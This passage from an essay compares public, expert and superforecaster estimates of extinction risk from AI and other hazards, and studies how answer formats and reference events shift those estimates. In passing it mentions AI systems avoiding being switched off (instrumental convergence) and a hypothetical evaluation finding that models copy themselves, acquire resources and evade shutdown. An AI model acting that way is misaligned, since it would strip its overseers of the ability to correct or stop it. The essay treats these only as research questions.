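which corresponds to nearly 300 million expected deaths. To put AI below other issues because of timing, the voter would have to think that most of the danger comes later and that governments can safely leave preparation until then. Some of those who rejected the 2023 statement seem to have skipped this step. Moss noticed that many treated AI's present inability to cause extinction as reason enough not to worry about it now.

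People could also leave AI out because they think nothing can be done, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, and 63% preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation. People who thought the outcome was settled would have little reason to want either. However, people may support a rule without expecting it to work, and the Institute, which advocates such rules, did not ask whether these would prevent extinction.

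#### Answers people don't act on

Finally, some voters who call extinction likely may not hold the belief firmly. Many people may have answered the extinction question without much thought, which would explain why expecting extinction is only weakly linked to ranking AI highly.

We might also see this if those who ranked AI highly were thinking about jobs. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, half of the students were concerned that AI would hurt their job prospects. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk had the least. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They draw these explanations from research on other subjects, and they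 are looking for a campaign message. Still, people who firmly believe in a danger may not be mobilised if they see no way to act on that belief.

The Harvard event gives more direct evidence of how firmly people hold their estimates. After about an hour of talk and discussion, 35 of the 89 people (39%) changed their estimated range for the probability of disaster, 29 of them to a higher one. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although they answered anonymously. Changing an estimate after hearing new arguments is also sensible, and does not prove that the earlier one was careless. But before the event, only 17% were very or completely confident in their estimates, even though the group was interested enough to spend an evening on the subject.

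## Expert and forecaster estimates across hazards

Specialists and practised forecasters were much harder to persuade than the Harvard audience. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 of them debated AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change for four months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side did much to change the other's views. Because the same people judged several hazards, the tournament gives some idea of how people who have thought at length about the other hazards rank AI against them.

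### The tournament and its estimates

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that extinction is a difficult subject for a forecasting tournament because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find short-term events that stand in for the long-term outcome. The tournament offered prizes for good explanations as well as rewards for accuracy, and it scored long-range forecasts by a method that did not require waiting for the outcome.

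The tournament ran from June to October and, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, included two groups. The 80 domain experts specialized in a particular hazard or in existential risk generally. The 89 superforecasters were generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined a team from their own group, and later a mixed team. They then reviewed another team's arguments before giving their final forecasts.

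A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, so it could include outcomes with some survivors. The table gives the groups' estimates for 2100, and the last column shows the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters'.

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
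| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| Catastrophe from natural causes other than disease | 0.09% | 0.05% | 1.8 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

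For each separate hazard, the experts are specialists in that hazard, whereas the figures for any cause come from all the experts. (Whether the separate risks should add up to the total is a further question.)

The main tournament had no questions about extinction from pathogens, because its funders worried that the discussion could spread dangerous ideas. Participants instead answered those questions in surveys before and after the tournament. Superforecasters thought a natural pathogen was more likely than an engineered one to cause a catastrophe, while the biological specialists thought the opposite. Both groups' estimates of the probability of extinction from a natural pathogen were about ten times lower in the second survey than in the first.

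Climate change is missing from the table because the tournament's climate questions covered topics such as temperatures and clean technology, not extinction. There is a good case for leaving it out. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill both conclude that climate change is very unlikely to kill everyone directly. It could more plausibly contribute to extinction by causing famine or war, but forecasters would then have to decide whether deaths in a nuclear war over water counted as climate deaths, and their answers might depend as much on how they assigned blame as on how much danger they expected. However, climate change is one of the three hazards that ranked above AI in every opinion poll, so without it, AI's rank in the tournament is not directly comparable with its rank in those polls.

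### Where AI ranks

Even when judging AI beside nuclear war, superforecasters and experts both thought AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Members of the public who choose from a list put nuclear war far ahead of AI.

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but they ranked AI higher for extinction because they thought humanity would usually survive a nuclear war. Dividing their extinction estimates by their catastrophe estimates suggests that about one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes. These fractions are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. But they suggest another reason why the public ranks nuclear war so high. Someone who picks it as a likely cause of "human extinction" may be imagining billions of deaths without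 asking whether anyone would survive.

The participants also said how they would split an extra $10,000 among the hazards, how they would assign 100 new researchers, and how they would spend $50 billion if nobody was yet doing anything about any of the hazards. They answered before and after the tournament. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that superforecasters gave nuclear war the largest share of the $50 billion after the tournament.

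That exception makes sense if superforecasters thought nuclear war deserved more total funding but AI was underfunded at the time. They could then want the next $10,000 to go to AI even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely. Their answers show that priority can differ from probability, since they gave AI a higher priority than its probability of causing a catastrophe would suggest.

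### How much wider is the gap on AI?

Karger and colleagues report that experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI. The groups differed by 2.6 percentage points on extinction from AI and by about half a point on extinction from nuclear war, but the ratios were almost the same, with experts' estimates 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI and 7.4 times for nuclear war. AI stands out by both measures only for catastrophes, where experts' estimates were nearly six times the superforecasters' for AI and twice theirs for nuclear war.

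The largest ratio is for engineered pathogens, but it comes from very few people. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, 14 specialists completed the first survey and 7 the second, so their median of 1% is the fourth-highest of seven answers. The superforecasters' figure was about ten times higher in the first survey than in the second, and the specialists' was slightly lower, so the ratio before the tournament must have been about ten or a little less. Some of the change may be due to who dropped out.

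Each estimate in the expert column comes from a different group of specialists. AI specialists gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction, biological specialists gave engineered pathogens 1%, and nuclear specialists gave nuclear war 0.55%. The AI specialists may have given the highest estimate because AI is more dangerous, or because more pessimistic people study AI. The superforecaster column doesn't have this problem because the same group estimated every hazard, and they also gave AI the highest chance of causing extinction.

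Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, said in an interview that people's beliefs about the different risks were correlated (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Specialists exaggerating the importance of their own field would not alone explain this, because it would give people worried about AI no particular reason to worry about nuclear war too. Some participants may have thought the world was fragile in general, and others that it was resilient. A person's estimate for AI would then partly reflect a belief that has little to do with AI.

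Estimates also varied far more between individuals than between the groups. Estimates of the probability of extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%, leaving out seven people who answered zero and the most extreme 5% at each end.

### Why specialists were more worried

#### Novelty and past frequencies

People have little evidence about a new hazard, so we would expect them to disagree more about it. The catastrophe estimates fit this explanation. The groups nearly agreed about natural disasters such as asteroids, whose frequency scientists can estimate, and disagreed most about AI. The extinction estimates fit it less well, because nuclear weapons have existed since 1945 and the groups disagreed about them by almost as large a factor as about AI. Disagreement may depend on how far the outcome lies outside past experience rather than on how old the technology is. Forecasters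 can judge the chance of a terrible war partly from earlier wars and near misses, but no war has come close to killing everyone.

Superforecasters tend to start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. AI researchers had promised more than they delivered for decades, and one superforecaster recalled that many others suspected the progress of 2022 was more hype. The method's weakness is that someone has to choose what counts as similar. The base rate of extinction is zero if AI is one more new technology, but history is much less reassuring if AI is more like the arrival of a more capable species. Specialists who chose the second comparison could disagree with superforecasters about AI even if both groups reasoned carefully from the past.

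#### Selection

People who already fear AI may be more likely to become AI risk specialists or to join a tournament about extinction. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a grave threat. This selection probably explains part of the gap between the two groups on AI.

The movement's influence on the experts doesn't explain the gap on nuclear war so well. Ord, who is prominent in the movement, put the risk that nuclear war would destroy humanity's future within a century at 0.1%, counting permanent collapse as well as extinction. The nuclear specialists' estimate for extinction alone was more than five times as high. If the experts had simply brought the movement's views with them, their nuclear estimate should have been lower.

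#### Knowledge

Another possibility is that the specialists knew something the superforecasters didn't. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for such a difference in knowledge among 111 people with professional or graduate experience of AI. Those least concerned about catastrophic risks were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research. For example, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off.

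In Field's survey, safety researchers averaged 1.29 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) for the statement that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, while other academics averaged 2.93. The two groups disagree about how AI would behave, and reading the arguments could change a person's mind. But the survey can't show that reading them causes concern, because people who are already concerned have more reason to read about safety. Only 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and 9% of those, about ten people, were safety researchers. Neither side was better informed about everything, since the most concerned knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

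It is also not obvious whose knowledge is most relevant. Whether an AI system could kill everyone depends partly on how it works and partly on how governments, armies and scattered populations would respond. AI specialists are experts only on how the system works, and superforecasters may understand the response better than they do.

#### What more debate achieved

Some participants complained that the debate in the tournament was thin. One said that only about a third of their group took part, and another said that attempts at persuasion were spread over too many questions. If participants had not fully heard each other's arguments, longer discussions should have brought their views closer together.

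The Forecasting Research Institute tested this with 22 people chosen for their opposing views. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thought that by the end they understood each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged.

The two groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The most useful one they found would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. One possible event was an independent evaluator finding that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance, so the expected increase was less than a hundredth of a percentage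 point.

Both groups were confident that AI would exceed human performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. The groups were also much closer when asked about the next 1,000 years, with the sceptics putting the chance of a very bad outcome at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. This question was broader because it counted the loss of half of humanity as well as extinction, but the sceptics clearly did not think AI was safe. Much of the disagreement was about timing, which can look like disagreement about how dangerous AI is when estimates only run to 2100.

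#### Comparison as an explanation

Comparative ignorance is another possible explanation. Superforecasters who considered AI beside nuclear war may have felt they understood the politics of war better, and so hesitated to give AI a high probability. AI specialists would not have hesitated in this way. This explanation fits the catastrophe estimates but not the almost equal ratios for extinction.

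The tournament can't show whether comparing AI with other hazards raised, lowered or did not change the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate, because the organisers did not randomly assign a group to judge AI alone. Participants also saw seven earlier estimates of AI risk in their background material. Four of these were exactly 5%, which may have influenced participants as much as any other hazard did.

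### Who has been right so far

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probabilities the forecasters had given to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

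| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Multiplying the ratios favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence because it treats the results as independent.

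For climate technology, by contrast, superforecasters were more accurate than experts. Renewable hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. A tendency to expect rapid change in one's own field would explain both results, even if the AI experts had no special insight.

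Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A habit of expecting little change helps forecasters on such questions, but it may have made them less accurate on AI.

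Forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, including extinction, so it gives little reason to prefer one side's estimates. A relationship may exist but be too weak to detect with 38 questions, few of them about AI. Karger and colleagues also found that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence confirming their views when there is little danger of being embarrassed by the outcome. This could apply to sceptics too, since nobody's forecast for 2100 will be proved wrong soon.

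More recent forecasts had the same bias. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous mathematical challenges, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

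Todd's scoring includes some of his own forecasts and mostly covers what AI can do. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth and employment. Shorter-term forecasts have also been more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, where forecasters expected 62% and AI scored 82%.

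Superforecasters' own responses give a partial guide to how much these mistakes should change anyone's estimate of extinction. In one set of responses, their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, and it rose to 1% when they assumed that AI as capable as humans, or able to transform society, would arrive by 2070. So a superforecaster who now expects such AI much sooner has reason to raise the estimate several-fold. But 1% is still a third of the AI experts' 3%. The remaining disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, which benchmark scores don't measure.

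The tournament's forecasts are also old. Participants stopped updating them on October 31, 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### Asking researchers about AI alone

Surveys of AI researchers usually leave other hazards out. The largest of those by AI Impacts, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. It randomly assigned them to one of three questions about extinction:

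- The chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%.
- The chance that this happens because humans are unable to control future advanced AI systems. The median was 10%.
- The chance that future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years. The median was 5%.

The second question got the highest median, although its answer should logically be no higher than the first's, because it describes only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome in the first. Random assignment makes it unlikely that different kinds of people answered the two questions, so the wording probably made the difference. This may be the conjunction fallacy, as in YouGov's poll. However, many people give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a fairly small shift in opinion could have moved the median from one to the other.

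Answers to the third question should also have been lower than answers to the first, because a disaster within 100 years is less likely than a disaster at any time. The medians were equal, which could mean that researchers expected any disaster to come within the century, or that they paid little attention to the deadline. Kestin and Soares report that the mean answer to the first question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority of researchers thought the danger was very high.

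Selection seems to have mattered less here than in the tournament. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 15% of the researchers invited took part, and that the invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. The best evidence is that the median was also 5% among researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of AI smarter than humans. These researchers are unlikely to have joined because they feared extinction. This suggests that people can give a figure like 5% without having worried about AI for years, but it doesn't make the figure accurate. People who have barely thought about a question may choose 5% because it sounds suitably small.

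The gap between this 5% and the 3% from AI specialists in the tournament does not show that considering other hazards lowers estimates of AI risk. The researchers' question included permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, and for most of them it set no date by which the outcome had to occur. Either difference could explain the two-point gap. The tournament's specialists had also spent months debating with sceptics, while the researchers took a survey that lasted about 15 minutes. Changing a few words in the AI Impacts survey shifted the estimate by at least as much.

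AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. The forecast about mathematics that Todd found so far off came from that survey. In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). That suggests considerable unease, but it does not show how likely they thought extinction was.

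### Ranking the risks within AI

Risks within AI can also be judged alone or beside one another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study in which 272 experts considered 24 risks, ranging from privacy violations to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own.

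Each expert rated the severity of only the risks they had expertise in, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Later, every expert saw all 24 risks and chose the three that concerned them most. AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top both times. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked twentieth for severity but eighth among top concerns.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may be more salient, or that experts were concerned about things the severity scale missed. Either explanation may well apply to overreliance. Anyone who uses AI at work has probably seen a colleague trust it too much, whereas few people have seen a cyberattack up close. Overreliance may also seem important because it is common, even if no single case does much damage.

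This result counts against the idea that specialists always exaggerate their own subject. If they did, the specialists in overreliance should have ranked it higher than everyone else. But the study changed both the respondents and the questions, so it can't show that seeing the full list moved overreliance up. A difference of twelve places also doesn't necessarily reflect a large difference in opinion. The five highest severity scores all fell between 3.44 and 3.49. If scores further down were as close together, a slight change in ratings could have moved a risk many places.

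The study's experts gave much higher probabilities of catastrophe than tournament forecasters have. Assuming that governments and companies took no new measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and they put the chance for dangerous capabilities at 21.5%. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%.

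Most of this contrast may come from how "catastrophe" is defined. For Saeri and colleagues, it could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people. Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, so an expert could expect an AI "catastrophe" of that size by 2030 and still think extinction from AI very unlikely.

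## Answer scales and reference events

Estimates can change enormously even when the disaster stays the same, as the organisers of the 2022 tournament found when they surveyed the public. They recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific and asked them for the chances of the same disasters that experts and superforecasters had considered. The median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures were between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Ezra Karger recalled first wondering whether the superforecasters and experts had added anything, since the organisers could have just asked random people on the internet.

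They then went back to the same sample with a different question. This time people first saw ten reference events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). People then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each disaster.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after ten examples | Size of the fall |
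|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |
| AI figure divided by any-cause figure | 0.4 | 0.5 | |

With eight billion people alive, the first median, a 2% chance of extinction, corresponds to 160 million expected deaths. The second median, a chance of 1 in 30 million, corresponds to about 270, and would make AI a third as likely to end humanity as a randomly chosen baby is to become president.

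### AI's share of the total

Both estimates fell sharply, but their ratio hardly changed. The AI median was 0.4 times the all-cause median in the first survey and 0.5 times in the second. In the tournament, the ratio was 0.38 for superforecasters and 0.5 for experts. Perhaps people have a fairly steady idea that AI makes up a large part of the danger, but very little idea how large the total danger is. That would fit the research on evaluability, since people can compare two risks without knowing what number is normal for either.

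However, a ratio of medians is weak evidence about what individuals think, because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose only three people had taken both surveys:

| | AI, first survey | Any cause, first survey | AI's share | AI, second survey | Any cause, second survey | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1% | 5% | 20% | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 30 million | 100% |
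| Ben | 2% | 2% | 100% | 1 in 300 million | 1 in 15 million | 5% |
| Carol | 4% | 40% | 10% | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 10 million | 50% |
| Median | 2% | 5% | 20% | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 15 million | 50% |

The medians for AI and for any cause match those of the real surveys, so their ratio again goes from 0.4 to 0.5. But all three people changed their estimates of AI's share by a factor of at least five. To find out whether real respondents did the same, researchers would have to calculate AI's share from each person's answers separately.

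The ratio is also sensitive to rounding. If the first median for extinction from any cause had been 4% instead of 5%, the ratio would have been 0.5 both times. It could not have gone far above 0.5, because AI can't be more likely to cause extinction than all causes combined. A respondent who wrote the same tiny number for every disaster would have a ratio of 1 without comparing them.

### What changed between the surveys

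The organisers switched from percentages to "1 in X" and added examples, including some extremely unlikely events. The respondents were also answering for the second time, so they may have reconsidered, or guessed from the examples that the researchers thought their first answers were too high. A group that answered the percentage question twice would have shown how much repetition alone changes the answers.

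People who have discussed the result disagree about which change caused most of the effect. Some point to the percentages. We usually see percentages in settings such as election forecasts, where most figures lie between 5% and 95%, and "1 in a million" in connection with lotteries, so each format might suggest its own range of sensible answers. Others think that a list containing several tiny probabilities would lower people's answers in any format.

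An experiment could separate the effect of the examples from that of the answer format by asking some people for percentages and others for "1 in X", and showing examples to half of each group. If the examples lower estimates, people who read that lightning has a 0.0003% chance of killing them should give estimates about as low as people who read "1 in 300,000". If the format lowers them, people answering in "1 in X" should give tiny estimates even without examples. Another group could see only common events, such as rolling a five with a die, to test whether examples have to be improbable to lower estimates.

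### Percentages and odds

Percentages probably make small estimates too large. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes an "end-of-scale effect", which Baron and colleagues proposed in 2014. Someone whose considered estimate would be 0.1% can err upwards by almost 100 percentage points but downwards by only 0.1, so errors near the bottom of the scale push the average up. They need not raise the median, but rounding to whole numbers could. People who think in whole numbers have no option between 0% and 1%, so those who believe that extinction is barely possible may choose 1% to avoid calling it impossible.

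Even 15% can seem like a small number. Karger recalled a *New York Times* podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, discussed the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards the lower end, then suggested about 15%. That is very high by Karger's standards, but Khan may have meant it to mean "probably not".

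The "1 in X" format has the opposite problem, because X has no upper limit. A respondent who means only "very unlikely" can change 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million by adding three zeros, and has no obvious place to stop. On a percentage scale, everything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million falls between 0% and 1%.

*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that the same risk seemed greater when written as "1 in x" than as a percentage, by 30 points on the researchers' measure of perceived risk. The formats "x in 100" and "x in 1000" raised it by 11 and 13 points. The participants were reading numbers rather than choosing them, so this doesn't necessarily mean that "1 in X" leads to higher estimates of extinction. If 1 in 1,000 feels more dangerous than 0.1%, someone who wants to express a slight danger must write a bigger X, and so give a lower estimate. The experiment included no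 risk below 0.1%, and the difference between formats may already have been shrinking at that level, so we can't infer much from it about an answer of 1 in 30 million.

Research on avalanche warnings gives more direct evidence because its participants supplied the numbers. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, people in Scotland said what probability they thought a word such as "likely" conveyed. Those who answered with a frequency gave lower estimates on average than those who gave a percentage chance or rated their certainty from 0 to 100. In the frequency group, 54% took "likely" to mean 50% or less, compared with 18% in the percentage group. Frequency answers also varied more. The format can therefore lower estimates, but moving "likely" below 50% is a very small change compared with a 600,000-fold one.

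Baruch Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor found a larger effect in *Judged Lethality* (1983). They asked some people how many die out of every 100,000 who catch influenza, and the average answer was 393. They told others that 80 million Americans caught influenza in a normal year and asked how many of them died. The average answer was about 4,800, or 6 per 100,000. A different way of asking for the same death rate had changed it about 65-fold, with no lightning or coins to compare it with. (The true rate was about 1 per 100,000, so the second group came much closer.)

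Some respondents may misunderstand "1 in X." *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the larger number means the larger risk. A respondent making that mistake in the extinction survey would write a huge X to express great alarm. The examples should have prevented some of these errors, because a coin clearly lands tails more often than a baby becomes president. Researchers could look for remaining errors by checking whether people who gave high percentages in the first survey gave especially large values of X in the second.

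The same guide says that frequencies may be more useful for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals, but percentages may be better for some other forecasts. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) reports an experiment by Joslyn and Nichols in which people understood a weather forecast better as a probability than as a frequency. In earlier experiments by Joslyn and others, the format mattered much less than whether the wording matched the decision people had to make. People deciding whether to warn of winds above 20 knots made few errors when they read the chance of winds above 20 knots. But weather forecasts seldom involve chances as small as 1 in a million, so these results don't show that people can use percentages well for extinction.

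### What reference events do to an estimate

The other possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen. Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues came across it in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), in which people estimated how many Americans died each year from about 40 causes, such as tornadoes, strokes and homicide. To give people a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that about 50,000 died in motor vehicle accidents and another that about 1,000 died from electrocution. Both figures were accurate. People who read the electrocution figure gave lower estimates for most of the other causes, and the smallest estimates differed between the groups by a factor of about five.

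People could have adjusted too little from the number they were given, but a mistaken comparison between causes could produce the same result. Suppose a woman thinks that road accidents kill ten times as many people as electrocution, when the true ratio is fifty. If she starts from 50,000 road deaths, she will estimate 5,000 deaths from electrocution. If she starts from 1,000 electrocutions, she will estimate 10,000 road deaths. Her estimates for other causes, such as tornadoes, will also be five times lower in the second case, even though she compares the causes the same way in both.

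Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people's sense of which causes of death were more frequent was quite consistent across different methods of asking, but that people consistently overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. If people treat extinction like other rare causes of death, a percentage they give without help is probably too high. But people hear about tornadoes and strokes in the news, and nobody has seen an extinction. This may be why a fifty-fold difference between reference causes changed the estimates of deaths only about five-fold, while the examples and the new format together changed the extinction estimates much more.

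In another follow-up, Karger's team tested the effect of the examples by removing the least likely ones from the list. Several people then chose the lowest probability that remained. Someone who did this would answer 1 in 10 million if the list ended with the newborn president and 1 in 300,000 if it ended with lightning, a 33-fold difference with no change of belief. Karger suggested that these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may only be trying to say that the risk is very low. On the second interpretation, they mean "less likely than anything you've shown me", and the number recorded depends on which examples the researchers chose.

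This result shows that the examples partly explain the answers, at least for those people. It doesn't show that they are the main explanation, because a person who picks the lowest item on a list might also have written an enormous X without a list.

Reference events can also raise an estimate. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably killed more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The comparison raised her estimate at least 14-fold and brought it much closer to the correct answer, about 1 in 50,000. Karger acknowledged that one person's success can't show that reference events help on average.

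The lightning figure helped Rodriguez because she knew something about both lightning and stings, so she could ask which kills more people. It is much harder to say whether AI is more likely to end humanity than lightning is to kill a particular person, because the two have almost nothing in common. Hsee's students could judge a CD player's distortion once they knew the range on the market, but they were comparing it with other CD players. A list that runs from coins to presidents shows how small a probability can be, but not where extinction belongs on the list.

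An older proposal had the same limitation. *The Improbability Scale* suggested replacing small probabilities with a logarithm,

IS = −log₁₀(p)

where p is the probability, so that each extra point means an event ten times less likely. Rolling a seven with two dice scores 0.8, being struck by lightning within a given year 5.4, a royal flush in five cards 5.8 and winning the Powerball lottery 8.1. The public's 2% for extinction from AI would score 1.7 and its 1 in 30 million would score 7.5. The first is close to the dice and the second is between the royal flush and the lottery. The scale makes it obvious how far apart the two answers are, and people could learn to use it from events that mean something to them. They would still have to decide whether AI was more like the dice or the lottery.

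### Would experts and superforecasters move as far?

When Rodriguez and Harris published the interview in September 2024, the organisers had not yet tried the second format on either group. The effect would probably be smaller in these groups, because most of the experts had formed opinions about extinction before the tournament and superforecasters have a lot of practice with probabilities. The superforecasters were also willing to give answers below 1% in the percentage format. Their medians included 0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear war.

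But the effect could be far smaller than it was for the public and still matter. The two groups' estimates differ eight-fold, so if the second format lowered the AI experts' 3% by a factor of ten, to 0.3%, it would be less than the superforecasters gave. If both groups' estimates fell a thousand-fold, the superforecasters' figure would be about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' about 1 in 33,000. The experts would still be more worried, but their estimate would no longer sound like a reason for emergency measures to most people.

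The answer scale can affect even experts' estimates. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), medical specialists estimated probabilities about patients with cancer of the oesophagus by marking several estimates on one line, labelled only at 0, 0.5 and 1. The specialists were uncomfortable with the line because it gave them little guidance, and they seemed to space their marks partly to look neat. When researchers asked them to choose between imaginary lotteries instead, the specialists often found the lotteries too hard to picture. The researchers also asked them to imagine 100 patients and say how many would have a certain characteristic. Doctors naturally think this way, but the method doesn't work for very small probabilities, because even one patient in 100 is 1%.

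These specialists knew their subject but had little practice in stating probabilities, so the AI experts resemble them more than the superforecasters do. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, AI researchers' median answer about extinction also varied with the wording, from 5% to 10%. That is only a two-fold difference, and all the wordings used the same percentage format. It is not yet known how far a new format would change the answers, but finding out would cost little.

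### Is either answer right?

The second set of figures came with more information, which might seem a reason to prefer it. But the figure for extinction from any cause looks too low. If humanity had a 1 in 15 million chance of dying out in the 78 years to 2100, and the risk stayed the same afterwards, it could expect to last for

78 × 15 million ≈ 1.2 billion years

A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so we might well last longer, but an estimate a thousand times longer implies almost no risk from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI. Probably few respondents believed the risk was that low.

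The 5% is harder to test in this way. At a constant 5% every 78 years, humanity would last about 1,500 years on average, and it has already existed for some 300,000. So anyone who believes the 5% must think this century is far more dangerous than earlier ones. Many people who worry about nuclear weapons and AI do think that, and humanity's past survival can't prove them wrong. The lifespans of mammal species can't be used to test the AI figure in either survey either, because no earlier species built AI.

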